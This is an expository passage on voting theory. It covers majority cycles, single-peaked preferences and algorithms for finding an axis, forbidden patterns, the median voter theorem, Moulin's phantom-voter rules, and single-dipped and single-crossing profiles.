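# Single-peaked preferences, related domain restrictions, and how many dimensions a spatial model of voting needs

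## Ranked ballots, majority cycles and restrictions on preferences

Voters have single-peaked preferences when they share one ordering of the alternatives, such as from left to right, and each voter likes an alternative less the farther it lies to either side of their favourite. Such preferences matter in voting theory because they prevent majority cycles, which can occur when there are three or more alternatives. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives *a*, *b* and *c* from best to worst as abc, bca and cab. The first and third voters prefer *a* to *b*, the first and second prefer *b* to *c*, and the second and third prefer *c* to *a*. So *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by two votes to one. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members would prefer a particular other one.

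The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Each of the three voters has a coherent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their rankings are combined.

A *ballot* is one voter's ranking of all the alternatives, without ties unless stated, and a *profile* is the list of all voters' ballots. The number of voters is *n* and the number of alternatives is *m*. One alternative beats another in the *majority relation* when more voters rank it higher. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other alternative, while a *weak* Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other. When *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, the three form a *majority cycle*. A profile can have both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. With the ballots dabc, dbca and dcab, for example, *d* is the Condorcet winner because every voter ranks it first, although *a*, *b* and *c* form a cycle.

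### How often cycles occur

Three voters can rank three alternatives in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Twelve of these profiles produce a majority cycle: the three ballots above in any order, and their reversals cba, acb and bac in any order. If all profiles are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is one in eighteen. Drawing each voter's ballot independently and uniformly from all *m*! rankings is called *impartial culture*. According to *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024), Guilbaud was the first to use it, in a 1952 study of Condorcet's paradox.

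More voters do not make the problem go away. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) has a neat way to see this for three alternatives and an odd number of voters. Write each ballot as three signs: *x* is +1 if the voter puts *a* above *b* and −1 otherwise, and *y* and *z* record in the same way whether *b* is above *c* and *c* above *a*. No single ranking has three equal signs. The group has a cycle exactly when the three majority signs *X*, *Y* and *Z* are equal, and the expression

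$$\tfrac14\,(1 + XY + YZ + ZX)$$

is 1 in that case and 0 in every other, so its average is the probability of a cycle. On a random ballot the product *xy* averages −1/3. For a large electorate the average of *XY* then approaches (2/π) arcsin(−1/3), or about −0.216, and the probability of a cycle approaches 8.8%. The remaining 91.2% is the probability of a Condorcet winner, which *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) gives as (3/2π) arccos(−1/3).

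With more alternatives the odds get worse. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, restate a 1971 formula of May's for the chance that a given alternative is the Condorcet winner when *n* is very large. Multiplied by *m*, it becomes the chance that there is one at all:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u^2}\,\bigl(1-\Phi(u)\bigr)^{m-1}\,du,$$

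where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For seven alternatives this comes to about 63%. If the number of voters stays fixed while alternatives multiply, the chance goes all the way to zero. Lisa Sauermann determined the rate in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022): with 2*k* − 1 voters it shrinks like *m* to the power −(*k* − 1)/*k*, which for three voters means like one over the square root of *m*.

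Researchers do not treat impartial culture as a description of real electorates. Boehmer and colleagues call it a common yardstick and urge researchers to use other models alongside it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports that Gehrlein and Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies and concluded that majority cycles are possible in practice but probably not widespread. Sauermann points out, contrary to some earlier authors, that impartial culture is also not the model that makes cycles most likely. If each ballot is equally likely to be abc, bca or cab, each voter ranks *a* above *b* with probability 2/3, and the same holds for *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. A cycle is then almost certain in a large electorate. Whether reducing the number of different ballots protects against cycles therefore depends on which ballots remain.

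The *swap distance*, or Kendall tau distance, between two ballots is the number of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. It equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ballot into the other. Any two of the ballots abc, bca and cab are at distance 2, and the maximum for three alternatives is 3. In the Mallows model, a standard alternative to impartial culture, the probability of a ballot is proportional to $e^{-\rho d}$, where *d* is its swap distance from a reference ranking. Setting ρ to zero gives impartial culture. Caizergues and colleagues note that for any ρ above zero, however small, the top alternative of the reference ranking becomes the Condorcet winner with a probability that tends to 1 as voters are added. The 8.8% therefore depends on exact balance, and a slight common leaning of this kind removes it in a large electorate.

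### Two theorems that assume unrestricted ballots

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible profile into a group ranking, with ties permitted, and also meet three conditions. First, when all voters strictly prefer *x* to *y*, the group ranking must put *x* above *y*. Second, the group's order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how the voters order those two. Third, there must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always reappear in the group ranking. Any replacement for pairwise majority voting that always produces a group ranking must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

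The assumption of unrestricted ballots lies in the words "every possible profile". Arrow let voters declare ties, which makes 13 rankings of three alternatives and, for three voters, 13³ = 2,197 profiles, all of which the procedure has to handle. Weaker assumptions would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that typical proofs need only some three alternatives that voters may rank in any way at all, and then abc, bca and cab are bound to be among the admissible ballots. Majority voting itself respects unanimity and compares alternatives strictly two at a time. Its failing is the cycle. So if the profiles that can occur all have a majority relation without cycles or other breaches of transitivity, majority voting does everything Arrow wanted except cope with the profiles that never arise. (There must be enough variety left that no voter is always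 on the winning side, since Arrow's definition would count such a voter as a dictator.)

The other theorem concerns strategic voting under rules that pick a single winner. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. Plurality voting, which elects the alternative with the most first places, is not strategyproof. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters. The first puts *a* first, the second puts *b* first, and the third prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If the third voter votes honestly, all three alternatives tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects *a*, that voter's last choice. If the third voter puts *b* first instead, *b* wins.

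Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite independently published in 1975, a general result about rules that name one winner without using chance. If there are three or more alternatives and each wins under some profile, then either the rule always elects one fixed voter's favourite, or some voter in some profile can gain by submitting a false ranking. Here too, voters may submit any ranking, whatever the others submit, and the rule must name a winner even when the majority relation is a cycle.

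The result no longer holds if we consider only profiles that have a Condorcet winner. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give a short argument that electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof on these profiles. Suppose honest ballots elect *a*, and a voter who prefers *b* to *a* lies to get *b* elected. The majority that ranked *a* above *b* did not include this voter, so *b* still loses to *a* and cannot be the Condorcet winner. Campbell and Kelly found that, with an odd number of voters, this is the only strategyproof rule on these profiles that is not a dictatorship and allows every alternative to win.

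### Restrictions on ballots and restrictions on profiles

A *domain restriction* is a condition that limits which preferences can occur, but the term has two uses that are easy to confuse. In much of the economic literature, it means a list of permitted ballots from which each voter may choose freely. Elkind and colleagues use it to mean a set of permitted profiles, which is more general because whether a ballot is allowed can depend on the other ballots in the profile.

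Single-peakedness can be a condition on each ballot or on the profile as a whole. If the left-to-right order *a*, *b*, *c* is fixed in advance, as it might be for three tax rates, the permitted ballots are abc, bac, bca and cba. A voter who submits acb then breaks the rule no matter what anyone else does. If the condition is only that some order fits all the voters, no single ballot can violate it, not even acb. With three alternatives, a profile meets this condition exactly when at least one alternative is never ranked last. Any two of the ballots abc, bca and cab meet it, but all three together do not, because each alternative is ranked last once.

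Someone who has only the ballots and no prior knowledge of the alternatives can only check whether some order of the alternatives makes the profile single-peaked. A fixed order is more natural for studying strategyproofness, because otherwise a false ballot might change the order.

A restriction on preferences is *hereditary* if, whenever a profile satisfies it, so does every profile obtained by deleting voters, alternatives or both. Single-peakedness is hereditary because the remaining voters' preferences are still single-peaked along the original order, with any deleted alternatives removed from it.

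A profile with a Condorcet winner can lose it when voters or alternatives are deleted. Elkind and colleagues use the four ballots abc, abc, bca and cab. Here *a* beats *b* by three to one and ties with *c* at two all, so *a* is a weak Condorcet winner. Deleting one of the two abc voters brings back the original cycle, which has no Condorcet winner, weak or outright. The same can happen without a tie. With a third abc ballot, *a* is an outright Condorcet winner, beating *b* by four to one and *c* by three to two, but deleting two of the three abc voters again leaves the cycle. Deleting an alternative can also leave a cycle. In the profile dabc, dbca, dcab, *d* is the Condorcet winner, but if *d* withdraws, the remaining alternatives form a cycle.

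If a hereditary restriction guarantees at least a weak Condorcet winner in every profile that meets it, then no such profile can contain a majority cycle. Deleting every alternative outside the cycle would leave a profile that still meets the restriction but has no weak winner, because each remaining alternative loses to another. Heredity also makes it easier to show that a profile violates a restriction. Peters observes in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) that any hereditary restriction can be described by the configurations it excludes. Finding one such *forbidden pattern*, made up of a few voters and a few alternatives, is enough to show that a set of ten thousand ballots does not meet the restriction.

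### Voters and alternatives as points

The spatial model of voting gives one explanation of where structured ballots might come from. It assigns each voter *i* a point $x_i$, the voter's *ideal point*, and each alternative *a* a point $x_a$, all in a space of *d* dimensions. A profile is *d-Euclidean* if one can choose the points so that, for every voter *i* and every two alternatives *a* and *b*,

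$$i \text{ ranks } a \text{ above } b \iff \lVert x_i - x_a\rVert < \lVert x_i - x_b\rVert,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. One dimension might be a left–right scale, and two might be economic and social policy, though nothing in the definition requires the axes to have a meaning. Only the order of the distances counts, so shifting, rotating or enlarging the whole picture changes nothing. The restriction is hereditary for every *d*, since one can simply erase points.

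A spatial model in the plane can produce the three ballots of the cycle. If *a*, *b* and *c* are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and one voter is near *a* but slightly towards *b*, another near *b* but slightly towards *c*, and the third near *c* but slightly towards *a*, then their rankings by distance are abc, bca and cab. A spatial model therefore does not rule out cycles unless the space is a line.

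The first question about a set of ballots is whether there is an axis, a single left-to-right order of the alternatives, on which every ballot is single-peaked. If there is none, the ballots may still meet a weaker condition that excludes majority cycles. A stricter test than single-peakedness is whether voters and alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter ranks nearer alternatives higher. If they can't, a plane may be enough, but an exact answer for the plane can be very hard to compute. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025) cites Peters's proof that in two or more dimensions the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. If a plane is too small, the remaining question is the smallest number of dimensions that fits the ballots. It has to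 be the smallest because any profile fits in enough dimensions, and a model that could fit any ballots gives no evidence about these voters.

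## How to test ballots for single-peakedness and find the majority winner

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, in a paper on how groups reach decisions. He found little help in economics at the time, and Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, quotes his remark that "there is no part of economic theory which applies". Black considered votes on a quantity, such as a tax rate or a price, where single-peaked preferences are natural. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician's second choice were 70% and the third 40%. A graph of how much the politician likes each rate should rise to one peak, at 20%, and then fall.

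The alternatives need not be numbers. Candidates for office will do, as long as one axis makes sense of every voter's ranking.

### Three equivalent definitions

A ballot is single-peaked on a given axis if it meets any one of these conditions:

- If *b* lies between the voter's favourite and *a* on the axis, the voter ranks *b* above *a*.
- If *b* lies between *a* and *c* on the axis, the voter does not rank *b* below both of them. A ballot that does so has a *valley* at *b*.
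- For every number *k*, the voter's *k* best alternatives form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

The first condition is close to Black's own wording, and the second is essentially the one Kenneth Arrow used in 1951. Each implies the next, and the third implies the first. Suppose a ballot falls steadily from its peak but has a valley at *b*, so that it ranks *b* below *a* on its left and *c* on its right. The favourite cannot be *b*. If the favourite is to the left of *b*, then *b* lies between it and *c*, so the voter ranks *b* above *c*, which contradicts the valley. If the favourite is to the right, the same argument works with *a*. Next, suppose the *k* best alternatives leave a gap on the axis. The voter ranks an alternative in the gap below one on each side of it, which is a valley. Finally, suppose all top segments are unbroken and *b* lies between the favourite and *a*. The top segment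 that ends with *a* includes the favourite and *a*, so it also includes *b*, and the voter must rank *b* above *a*.

On the axis *a b c d e*, the ballot cdbea is single-peaked because its top one, two, three and four choices (*c*, *cd*, *bcd* and *bcde*) each form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The ballot abedc is not single-peaked, because its third choice, *e*, skips over *c* and *d*. This creates a valley at *c*, which is ranked below both of its neighbours, *b* and *d*. To check a ballot against a known axis by hand, it is enough to look at each set of three neighbours and see whether the middle candidate is ranked last of the three. This works because whenever a candidate is ranked below some candidate on each side, at least one candidate is ranked below both of its immediate neighbours.

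None of the conditions restricts how a voter ranks alternatives on opposite sides of the peak. A voter whose favourite is *c* may submit cbade, which ranks everything on the left above everything on the right, or cdeba, which ranks everything on the right above everything on the left. Single-peakedness therefore depends only on the order of the alternatives along the axis, not on the distances between them.

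### How to search for an axis

Often nobody knows the axis beforehand, and trying every one is impractical. Karpov, in *Structure of single-peaked preferences*, counts *m*!/2 different axes for *m* alternatives, treating an axis and its mirror image as one. For ten alternatives, that is 1,814,400 axes.

A much quicker method starts from the bottom of the ballots. An alternative that some voter ranks last must be at an end of the axis, since anywhere else it would be a valley in that voter's ballot. So in a single-peaked profile, voters rank at most two different alternatives last. Once the alternatives at the ends are removed, the same reasoning applies to those that remain, and repeating it builds the axis from the outside in. Elkind and colleagues give the following version, which builds on earlier algorithms by Doignon and Falmagne and by Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk.

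1. List the alternatives that at least one voter ranks last. If there are three or more, stop, because no axis exists.
2. If there are two, put one at each end. If there is only one, put it at the left end, strike it from all ballots and go back to step 1, filling the axis from the left until two different last places turn up.
3. Strike the placed alternatives from every ballot and list the new last places. Three or more again mean that no axis exists.
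4. Check the orientation. Call the innermost alternatives placed so far *l* on the left and *r* on the right. Each newly listed alternative *x* has to go beside one of them. If a voter ranks *l* above *x* and *x* above *r*, and *x* is not this voter's favourite among the unplaced alternatives, then *x* must go beside *r*. If such a voter ranks *r* above *x* and *x* above *l*, then *x* must go beside *l*.
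5. If *x* would have to go on both sides, or two alternatives would have to go in the same place, stop, because no axis exists. Where the ballots leave the side open, either choice will do. Return to step 3 until at most one alternative is left, and put it in the gap.

The rule in step 4 also comes from the ban on valleys. If a voter ranks *l* above *x* above *r*, putting *x* beside *l* would leave it between *l* and the voter's favourite among the unplaced alternatives. The voter prefers both to *x*.

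The ballots bcade, cdbea and decba illustrate the search. Their last places are *e*, *a* and *a*, so *a* goes to the left end and *e* to the right. Without these two the ballots read bcd, cdb and dcb, and the new last places are *d*, *b* and *b*. The full ballots determine which of *b* and *d* goes on which side. The third voter ranks *e* above *b* above *a* and likes *d* best of the unplaced alternatives, so *b* must stand beside *a*. The first voter ranks *a* above *d* above *e* and likes *b* best of the unplaced alternatives, so *d* must stand beside *e*. Only *c* is left for the middle, and the axis is *a b c d e*. Swapping *b* and *d* would give *a d c b e*, which fails because *d* would separate *a* from *c* in the first voter's top three, *b*, *c* and *a*.

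If a fourth voter has the ballot abedc, the last-place alternatives become *e*, *a*, *a* and *c*. Three different alternatives would then have to be at an end of the axis, which has only two ends, so the search stops at step 1.

### How long the test takes

Bartholdi and Trick published the first fast test in 1986. Their test uses a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each alternative and a row for each top segment of each ballot. An entry is 1 if the alternative belongs to the segment. The profile is single-peaked exactly when some ordering of the columns makes the ones in every row adjacent. Methods for finding such an ordering already existed. The table has *mn* rows and *m* columns, so the running time grows like *m*²*n*. Doignon and Falmagne reduced this to *mn* + *m*² in 1994, and Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk reduced it to *mn* in 2008. The search above also runs in time proportional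 to *mn*. Reading the ballots already takes *mn* steps, so there is little left to gain.

Real voters often leave alternatives out or rank some of them as equal. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) studies whether the missing comparisons in such ballots can be filled in so that some axis fits. Deciding this takes time proportional to *m*²*n* for rankings with ties. The same bound holds for the common case of ballots that rank a few favourites and leave everything else at the bottom. If comparisons can be missing anywhere in the ranking, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input.

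### The two forbidden patterns

When no axis fits, two or three ballots are always enough to prove it. Ballester and Haeringer showed in 2011 that a profile is single-peaked if and only if it contains neither of two patterns, which *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (2018) calls the worst-diverse configuration and the α-configuration.

In the worst-diverse configuration, three voters each rank a different one of three alternatives below the other two. Whichever alternative lies between the other two on the axis, one voter ranks it below both, so that voter's preferences have a valley there and are not single-peaked.

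The α-configuration needs only two voters, but four alternatives. One voter ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, the other ranks *c* above *b* above *a*, and both rank *d* above *b*. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) lists the possible ballots as dabc or adbc for the first voter and dcba or cdba for the second. Since *c* is last on the first ballot and *a* is last on the second, they must be at the ends of the axis. On the axis *a b d c*, the first voter has a valley at *b*, between *a* and *d*, and on *a d b c*, the second voter has a valley at *b*, between *d* and *c*.

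It is easier to show that these patterns rule out an axis than that nothing else does. Elkind and colleagues prove the harder half by checking every point at which the search can fail and finding one of the patterns there. If voters rank three different alternatives last, those three form the worst-diverse configuration. If an alternative *x* would have to go on both sides, then one voter ranks *l* above *x* above *r*, another ranks *r* above *x* above *l*, and both prefer some unplaced alternative to *x*. These rankings form the α-configuration. If two alternatives would have to go in the same place, the proof takes more work, but one of the two patterns again appears.

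The four ballots of the example contain both patterns. The voters with bcade, cdbea and abedc each rank a different candidate last among *a*, *c* and *e*. The α-configuration appears only in cdbea and abedc. The first ranks *c* above *e* above *a*, the second ranks *a* above *e* above *c*, and both rank *b* above *e*. Removing either of the other two ballots would therefore not help. Removing cdbea would not help either, since *a*, *c* and *e* would each still be last on some ballot. Only abedc can be removed on its own to restore an axis.

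In practice, checking for the two-voter pattern (the α-configuration) usually seems to be enough to test for single-peakedness. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) looked for both patterns in a collection of real elections, and every election without the α-configuration was also free of the worst-diverse one.

Single-peaked here means Black's version, in which one axis fits all the alternatives and all the voters. *Counting Condorcet Domains* (2020) uses "Arrow's single-peaked" for a weaker condition, that among any three alternatives, at least one is never ranked last of the three on any ballot. This excludes the worst-diverse configuration but permits the α-configuration, so the ballots need not share an axis. Any two ballots meet the weaker condition, because two voters can rank at most two different alternatives last among three, but no single axis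 fits the ballots dabc and dcba.

### Why a single ballot proves nothing

A profile is single-peaked only if one axis fits every ballot. A common mistake is to check each ballot separately, which can't establish this because every ballot is single-peaked on some axis. Starting with a ballot's favourite and going down the ranking, adding each alternative at the left or right end, produces such an axis. Each of the *m* − 1 alternatives after the favourite can go at either end, so the ballot is single-peaked on $2^{m-1}$ axes. For the ballot abc they are *abc*, *bac*, *cab* and *cba*. Even abedc, the ballot that kept the example profile from being single-peaked, is single-peaked on 16 axes, including its own order *a b e d c*.

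A profile that has an axis may have several, so one should not read too much into the one the search returns. Doignon and Falmagne showed how to find them all. Their method uses every group of two or more alternatives that all voters rank above everything else, including the group of all alternatives. Reversing any of these groups in place on the axis gives another axis that fits, and combining the reversals gives all of them. With *t* groups there are $2^t$ axes. Elkind and colleagues use the ballots edbca, edcba and decab, where all three voters have *d* and *e* as their top two. The axes *a c e d b* and *a c d e b* both fit, and so do their mirror images. For a single ballot, each top segment of two or more alternatives is a group, which gives the $2^{m-1}$ axes again. In the example of bcade, cdbea and decba, the only group is the full set, so the axis *a b c d e* is unique apart from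 its mirror image.

We can count the ballots that fit a given axis by filling in a ballot from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on up to second place. The favourite is whatever is left. There are again *m* − 1 choices between two options, so one axis admits $2^{m-1}$ different ballots. This number matches the earlier one by coincidence, as the two count different things.

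The axis *a b c d e* admits 16 of the 120 possible ballots. Six of them have their peak at *c*, because there are six ways to interleave *b*, *a* with *d*, *e* while keeping each pair in order. Four have their peak at *b* and four at *d*. Only one starts with *a* and one with *e*, and each is the axis read from that end. With ten alternatives, an axis admits 512 of 3,628,800 ballots, or about one in 7,000, which helps explain why many voters with random ballots almost never share an axis. If only a few ballots fail to fit an axis, one can measure how far each is from the nearest ballot that does. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) shows how to do this in a number of steps proportional to *m*². For example, the ballot *abedc* is three swaps of adjacent alternatives from *abcde* and no closer to any other ballot that fits the axis *a b c d e*.

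### The median voter wins

Once there is an axis, the majority winner is easy to find by ordering the voters according to their favourites' positions on it. By Black's median voter theorem, if the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the middle voter, or *median voter*, is the Condorcet winner.

For the proof, suppose there are 2*k* − 1 voters, and let *c* be the favourite of the *k*-th, the median voter. Let *x* be any alternative to the left of *c*. The median voter and the *k* − 1 voters after them all have favourites at *c* or to its right. For each of them, *c* is either their favourite or lies between *x* and their favourite, so they rank *c* above *x*. These *k* voters are a majority of the 2*k* − 1. If *x* is to the right of *c*, the first *k* voters form the majority instead.

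The favourites on the ballots bcade, cdbea and decba are *b*, *c* and *d*, so the winner should be *c*. It beats *a* by three votes to none and each of *b*, *d* and *e* by two to one.

Once the axis is known, first places are enough to find the Condorcet winner. It is the candidate at whom the count of first places, starting from the left end, passes half the voters. Suppose 101 voters have single-peaked preferences on the same axis, and 40 of them put *b* first, 20 put *c* first and 41 put *e* first. The count reaches 40 at *b* and 60 at *c*, so *c* wins every pairwise vote despite having the fewest first places of the three. Plurality voting would elect *e*, even though *c* would beat *e* by 60 votes to 41.

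Beyond the theorem's result about the winner, single-peakedness also makes strict majority preference transitive, so if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*. Suppose instead that *c* beats or ties with *a*. At least half the voters then rank *c* above *a*, and more than half rank *a* above *b*, so at least one voter is in both groups and has the order *c*, *a*, *b*. In the same way, some voter has the order *a*, *b*, *c* and some voter has *b*, *c*, *a*. Each alternative is therefore ranked last of the three by some voter, which is the worst-diverse configuration that a single-peaked profile cannot contain. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so the majority relation is a complete ranking.

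In the example this ranking is cdbea, which is also the second voter's ballot. The majority ranking doesn't always match a voter's ballot. Elkind and colleagues give the ballots abcd, bcda and cbad, which are single-peaked on *a b c d*. The majority ranking is bcad, which no voter submitted. The median voter's ballot is guaranteed to match the majority ranking only in first place. But the majority ranking is always single-peaked on the voters' axis, as bcad is here.

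### What changes with an even number of voters

With an even number of voters, there are two middle voters. Every alternative from one's favourite to the other's is a weak Condorcet winner, meaning that no other alternative beats it. In one of Elkind and colleagues' examples, six voters on the axis *a b c d e* have the favourites *a*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *d* and *e*. The middle two are *b* and *d*, so the weak winners are *b*, *c* and *d*, even though no voter ranks *c* first.

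There is still no majority cycle, since the proof above allowed for ties. But the majority relation may no longer be a ranking. If the only ballots are the first two of the example, bcade and cdbea, then *a* ties with both *d* and *e*, because the voters disagree about each pair. In a ranking, two alternatives that tie with a third must also tie with each other, but both voters prefer *d* to *e*.

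Adding a fixed extra ballot solves this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method, which goes back to Hervé Moulin. One ballot that is single-peaked on the same axis is chosen in advance and added to the real ballots, whatever they are. The total is then odd. If the extra ballot is decba, the two voters above get the majority ranking cdbea, with *c* in first place. The extra ballot breaks ties but cannot change a result on which all the voters agree. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the extra ballot, and the choice favours some alternatives over others.

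### How this escapes Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible profile. Pairwise majority voting meets Arrow's conditions on unanimity and pairwise comparison, and by the argument about overlapping majorities, it always produces a ranking on single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters. It also has no dictator if every ballot that fits the axis is permitted, because the majority overrules any voter who ranks the alternatives from left to right along the axis while all the others rank them from right to left.

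Arrow discussed this way around his theorem in the last chapters of the book that contains it. According to *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019), he treated Black's condition as a case of "similarity" among voters. Such voters agree on the positions of the alternatives, even when they disagree completely about which is best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Papa, Mama and Baby Bear want their porridge hot, cold and warm, but all three think of it in terms of temperature.

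This escape works even if the axis changes from one vote to the next, as it might when a committee votes on a budget one day and on a site for a bridge the next. As long as each profile fits some axis, majority voting yields a ranking, and nobody needs to know the axis in advance. The extra ballot for an even number of voters does require knowing the axis in advance, because it must be set before they vote and must fit their axis.

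Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for an orderly majority relation, so majority voting can still work when the ballots have no axis. With the ballot abedc added, the example has four ballots and no axis, but *b*, *c* and *d* are all unbeaten and there is no majority cycle.

### Why voters cannot gain by misreporting

Electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof whenever one is guaranteed to exist, so the median rule is strategyproof for an odd number of voters. In the example, the voter with the ballot bcade would like *b* to win instead of *c*. This voter's favourite is already to the left of *c*, so claiming *a* as favourite would not move the median. Only claiming a favourite to the right of *c* would move it. If the voter claims *d*, the favourites become *c*, *d* and *d*, and *d* wins, which this voter likes less than *c*.

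The average does not have this property. Suppose three people's ideal budgets are 30, 40 and 50, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The average is 40. If the first person claims to want 0, the average falls to 30, which is what that person wanted. The median stays at 40 after the same lie.

Groups can't manipulate the median either. Voters who would gain from a move to the left already have favourites to the left of the median, and they can't push it farther left by misreporting them. The same holds on the right, and voters on opposite sides never gain from the same change.

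Barberà and colleagues cite Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), who found that one form of protection against manipulation by groups is impossible if the axis can differ from profile to profile.

### Moulin's phantom voters

On a fixed axis the median is far from the only strategyproof rule. Moulin described them all in 1980. Write $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the voters' favourites. A rule is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and never elects an alternative when everyone prefers some other one if and only if there are *n* − 1 fixed alternatives $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}$ such that the winner is always

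$$\operatorname{median}(t_1,\dots,t_n,\ \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}).$$

The fixed alternatives act like extra voters whose favourites never change, and economists call them *phantom voters*. The total number of values, 2*n* − 1, is always odd, so the median is unique.

Suppose three voters choose a number from 0 to 100 and their favourites are 10, 20 and 60. Three voters call for two phantoms. If these are at 30 and 50, the five values in order are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60, and the outcome is 30. The voter at 20 would prefer a lower number, but reporting 0 changes nothing, and reporting 40 raises the outcome to 40. Other phantoms give other rules:

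| Phantoms | Values in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 10, 20, 60, 100 | 20, the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 60 | 10, the lowest favourite |
| 100 and 100 | 10, 20, 60, 100, 100 | 60, the highest favourite |
| 30 and 50 | 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 30 |
| 33⅓ and 66⅔ | 10, 20, 33⅓, 60, 66⅔ | 33⅓ |

A group can choose its phantoms by deciding what the outcome should be when its voters split between the two ends of the scale. If a group of three wants 30 when two voters are at 0 and one is at 100, and 50 when one is at 0 and two are at 100, its phantoms are 30 and 50. Strategyproofness then determines the outcome in every other case. For example, if two voters report 10 and 60, the third can obtain any outcome from 30, by reporting 0, to 50, by reporting 100. To leave this voter no reason to lie, the rule must choose the point in that range nearest the reported favourite,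 which for a favourite of 20 is 30.

The last row of the table spaces the phantoms evenly. The result is close to the average of the favourites, which is 30 in the example, but unlike with the average, no voter can gain by misreporting their favourite. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports a theorem of Freeman and colleagues that, for dividing a budget between two uses, the rule with evenly spaced phantoms is the only strategyproof one that treats voters alike, responds continuously to their reports and is proportional. Proportional means, for example, that if two of three voters want to spend nothing on a project and the third wants to spend everything on it, the project gets a third of the money.

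Moulin also covered rules that give voters unequal power, with a more elaborate formula. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states it as

$$f(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\min_{S}\ \max\Bigl\{\max_{j\in S} t_j,\ \beta_S\Bigr\},$$

where *S* runs over all groups of voters, including the empty one. Each number $\beta_S$ is the outcome when the members of *S* all report the left end of the axis and everyone else reports the right end. Adding members to *S* can never move $\beta_S$ to the right. If $\beta_S$ is the left end whenever *S* includes the chair of a committee, and the right end otherwise, the formula always returns the chair's favourite, so dictatorship is one of these rules. The extra freedom costs a lot of parameters. Ten voters have 1,024 possible groups, whereas a rule that treats them alike needs only nine phantoms.

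By contrast, Campbell and Kelly showed that, with an odd number of voters, essentially only one rule is strategyproof on the larger collection of all profiles with a Condorcet winner. When fewer profiles are allowed, voters have fewer possible lies, so more rules are strategyproof. Barberà and colleagues note that Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) found still more strategyproof rules for voters whose preferences are also symmetric around the peak.

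Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, prove for alternatives arranged on a tree that a set of permitted ballots is single-peaked exactly when every one of a class of simple rules, which they call extreme rules, is strategyproof. The rule that elects the leftmost reported favourite illustrates this on a line, the simplest tree. Suppose a permitted ballot has its favourite to the right of *y* but ranks some *x* to the left of *y* above *y*. If another voter's favourite is *y* and nobody's is farther left, *y* wins, and a voter with the first ballot can make *x* win by claiming it as favourite. So this rule is strategyproof only if every permitted ballot ranks alternatives lower the farther they lie to the left of its favourite. The rule that elects the rightmost favourite requires the same on the right.

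### Single-dipped preferences

Preferences are *single-dipped*, or single-caved, when each voter has a worst point on the axis and likes alternatives more the farther they lie from it on either side. Residents might have such preferences when a town chooses the site of a polluting factory. The test is to reverse every ballot and search for an axis as before. With an odd number of voters, the majority relation is again a ranking. However, strategyproof rules are much scarcer than Moulin's, and any such rule can elect at most two alternatives.

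## What to try when no axis fits: ordering the voters, or arranging the alternatives on a tree

If no axis fits the ballots, two other structures are worth testing for, since either might still give an orderly majority relation. One is an ordering of the voters instead of the alternatives. The other is an arrangement of the alternatives on a tree instead of a line.

### Lining up the voters

A profile is *single-crossing* if the voters can be lined up so that, for every two alternatives, all the voters who prefer one stand to the left of all those who prefer the other. The ballots abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in the order given. Between the first and second voters, *c* moves above both *a* and *b*, between the second and third, *b* moves above *a*, and no pair switches back. Yet no axis fits these ballots, because each of the three alternatives comes last on one of them.

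The idea of ordering the voters comes from economic models of income taxation, such as those in Mirrlees (1971) and Roberts's *Voting over income tax schedules* (1977). If a voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, poorer voters should prefer it too, since they pay less for the same public benefits. The voters can therefore be ordered by income.

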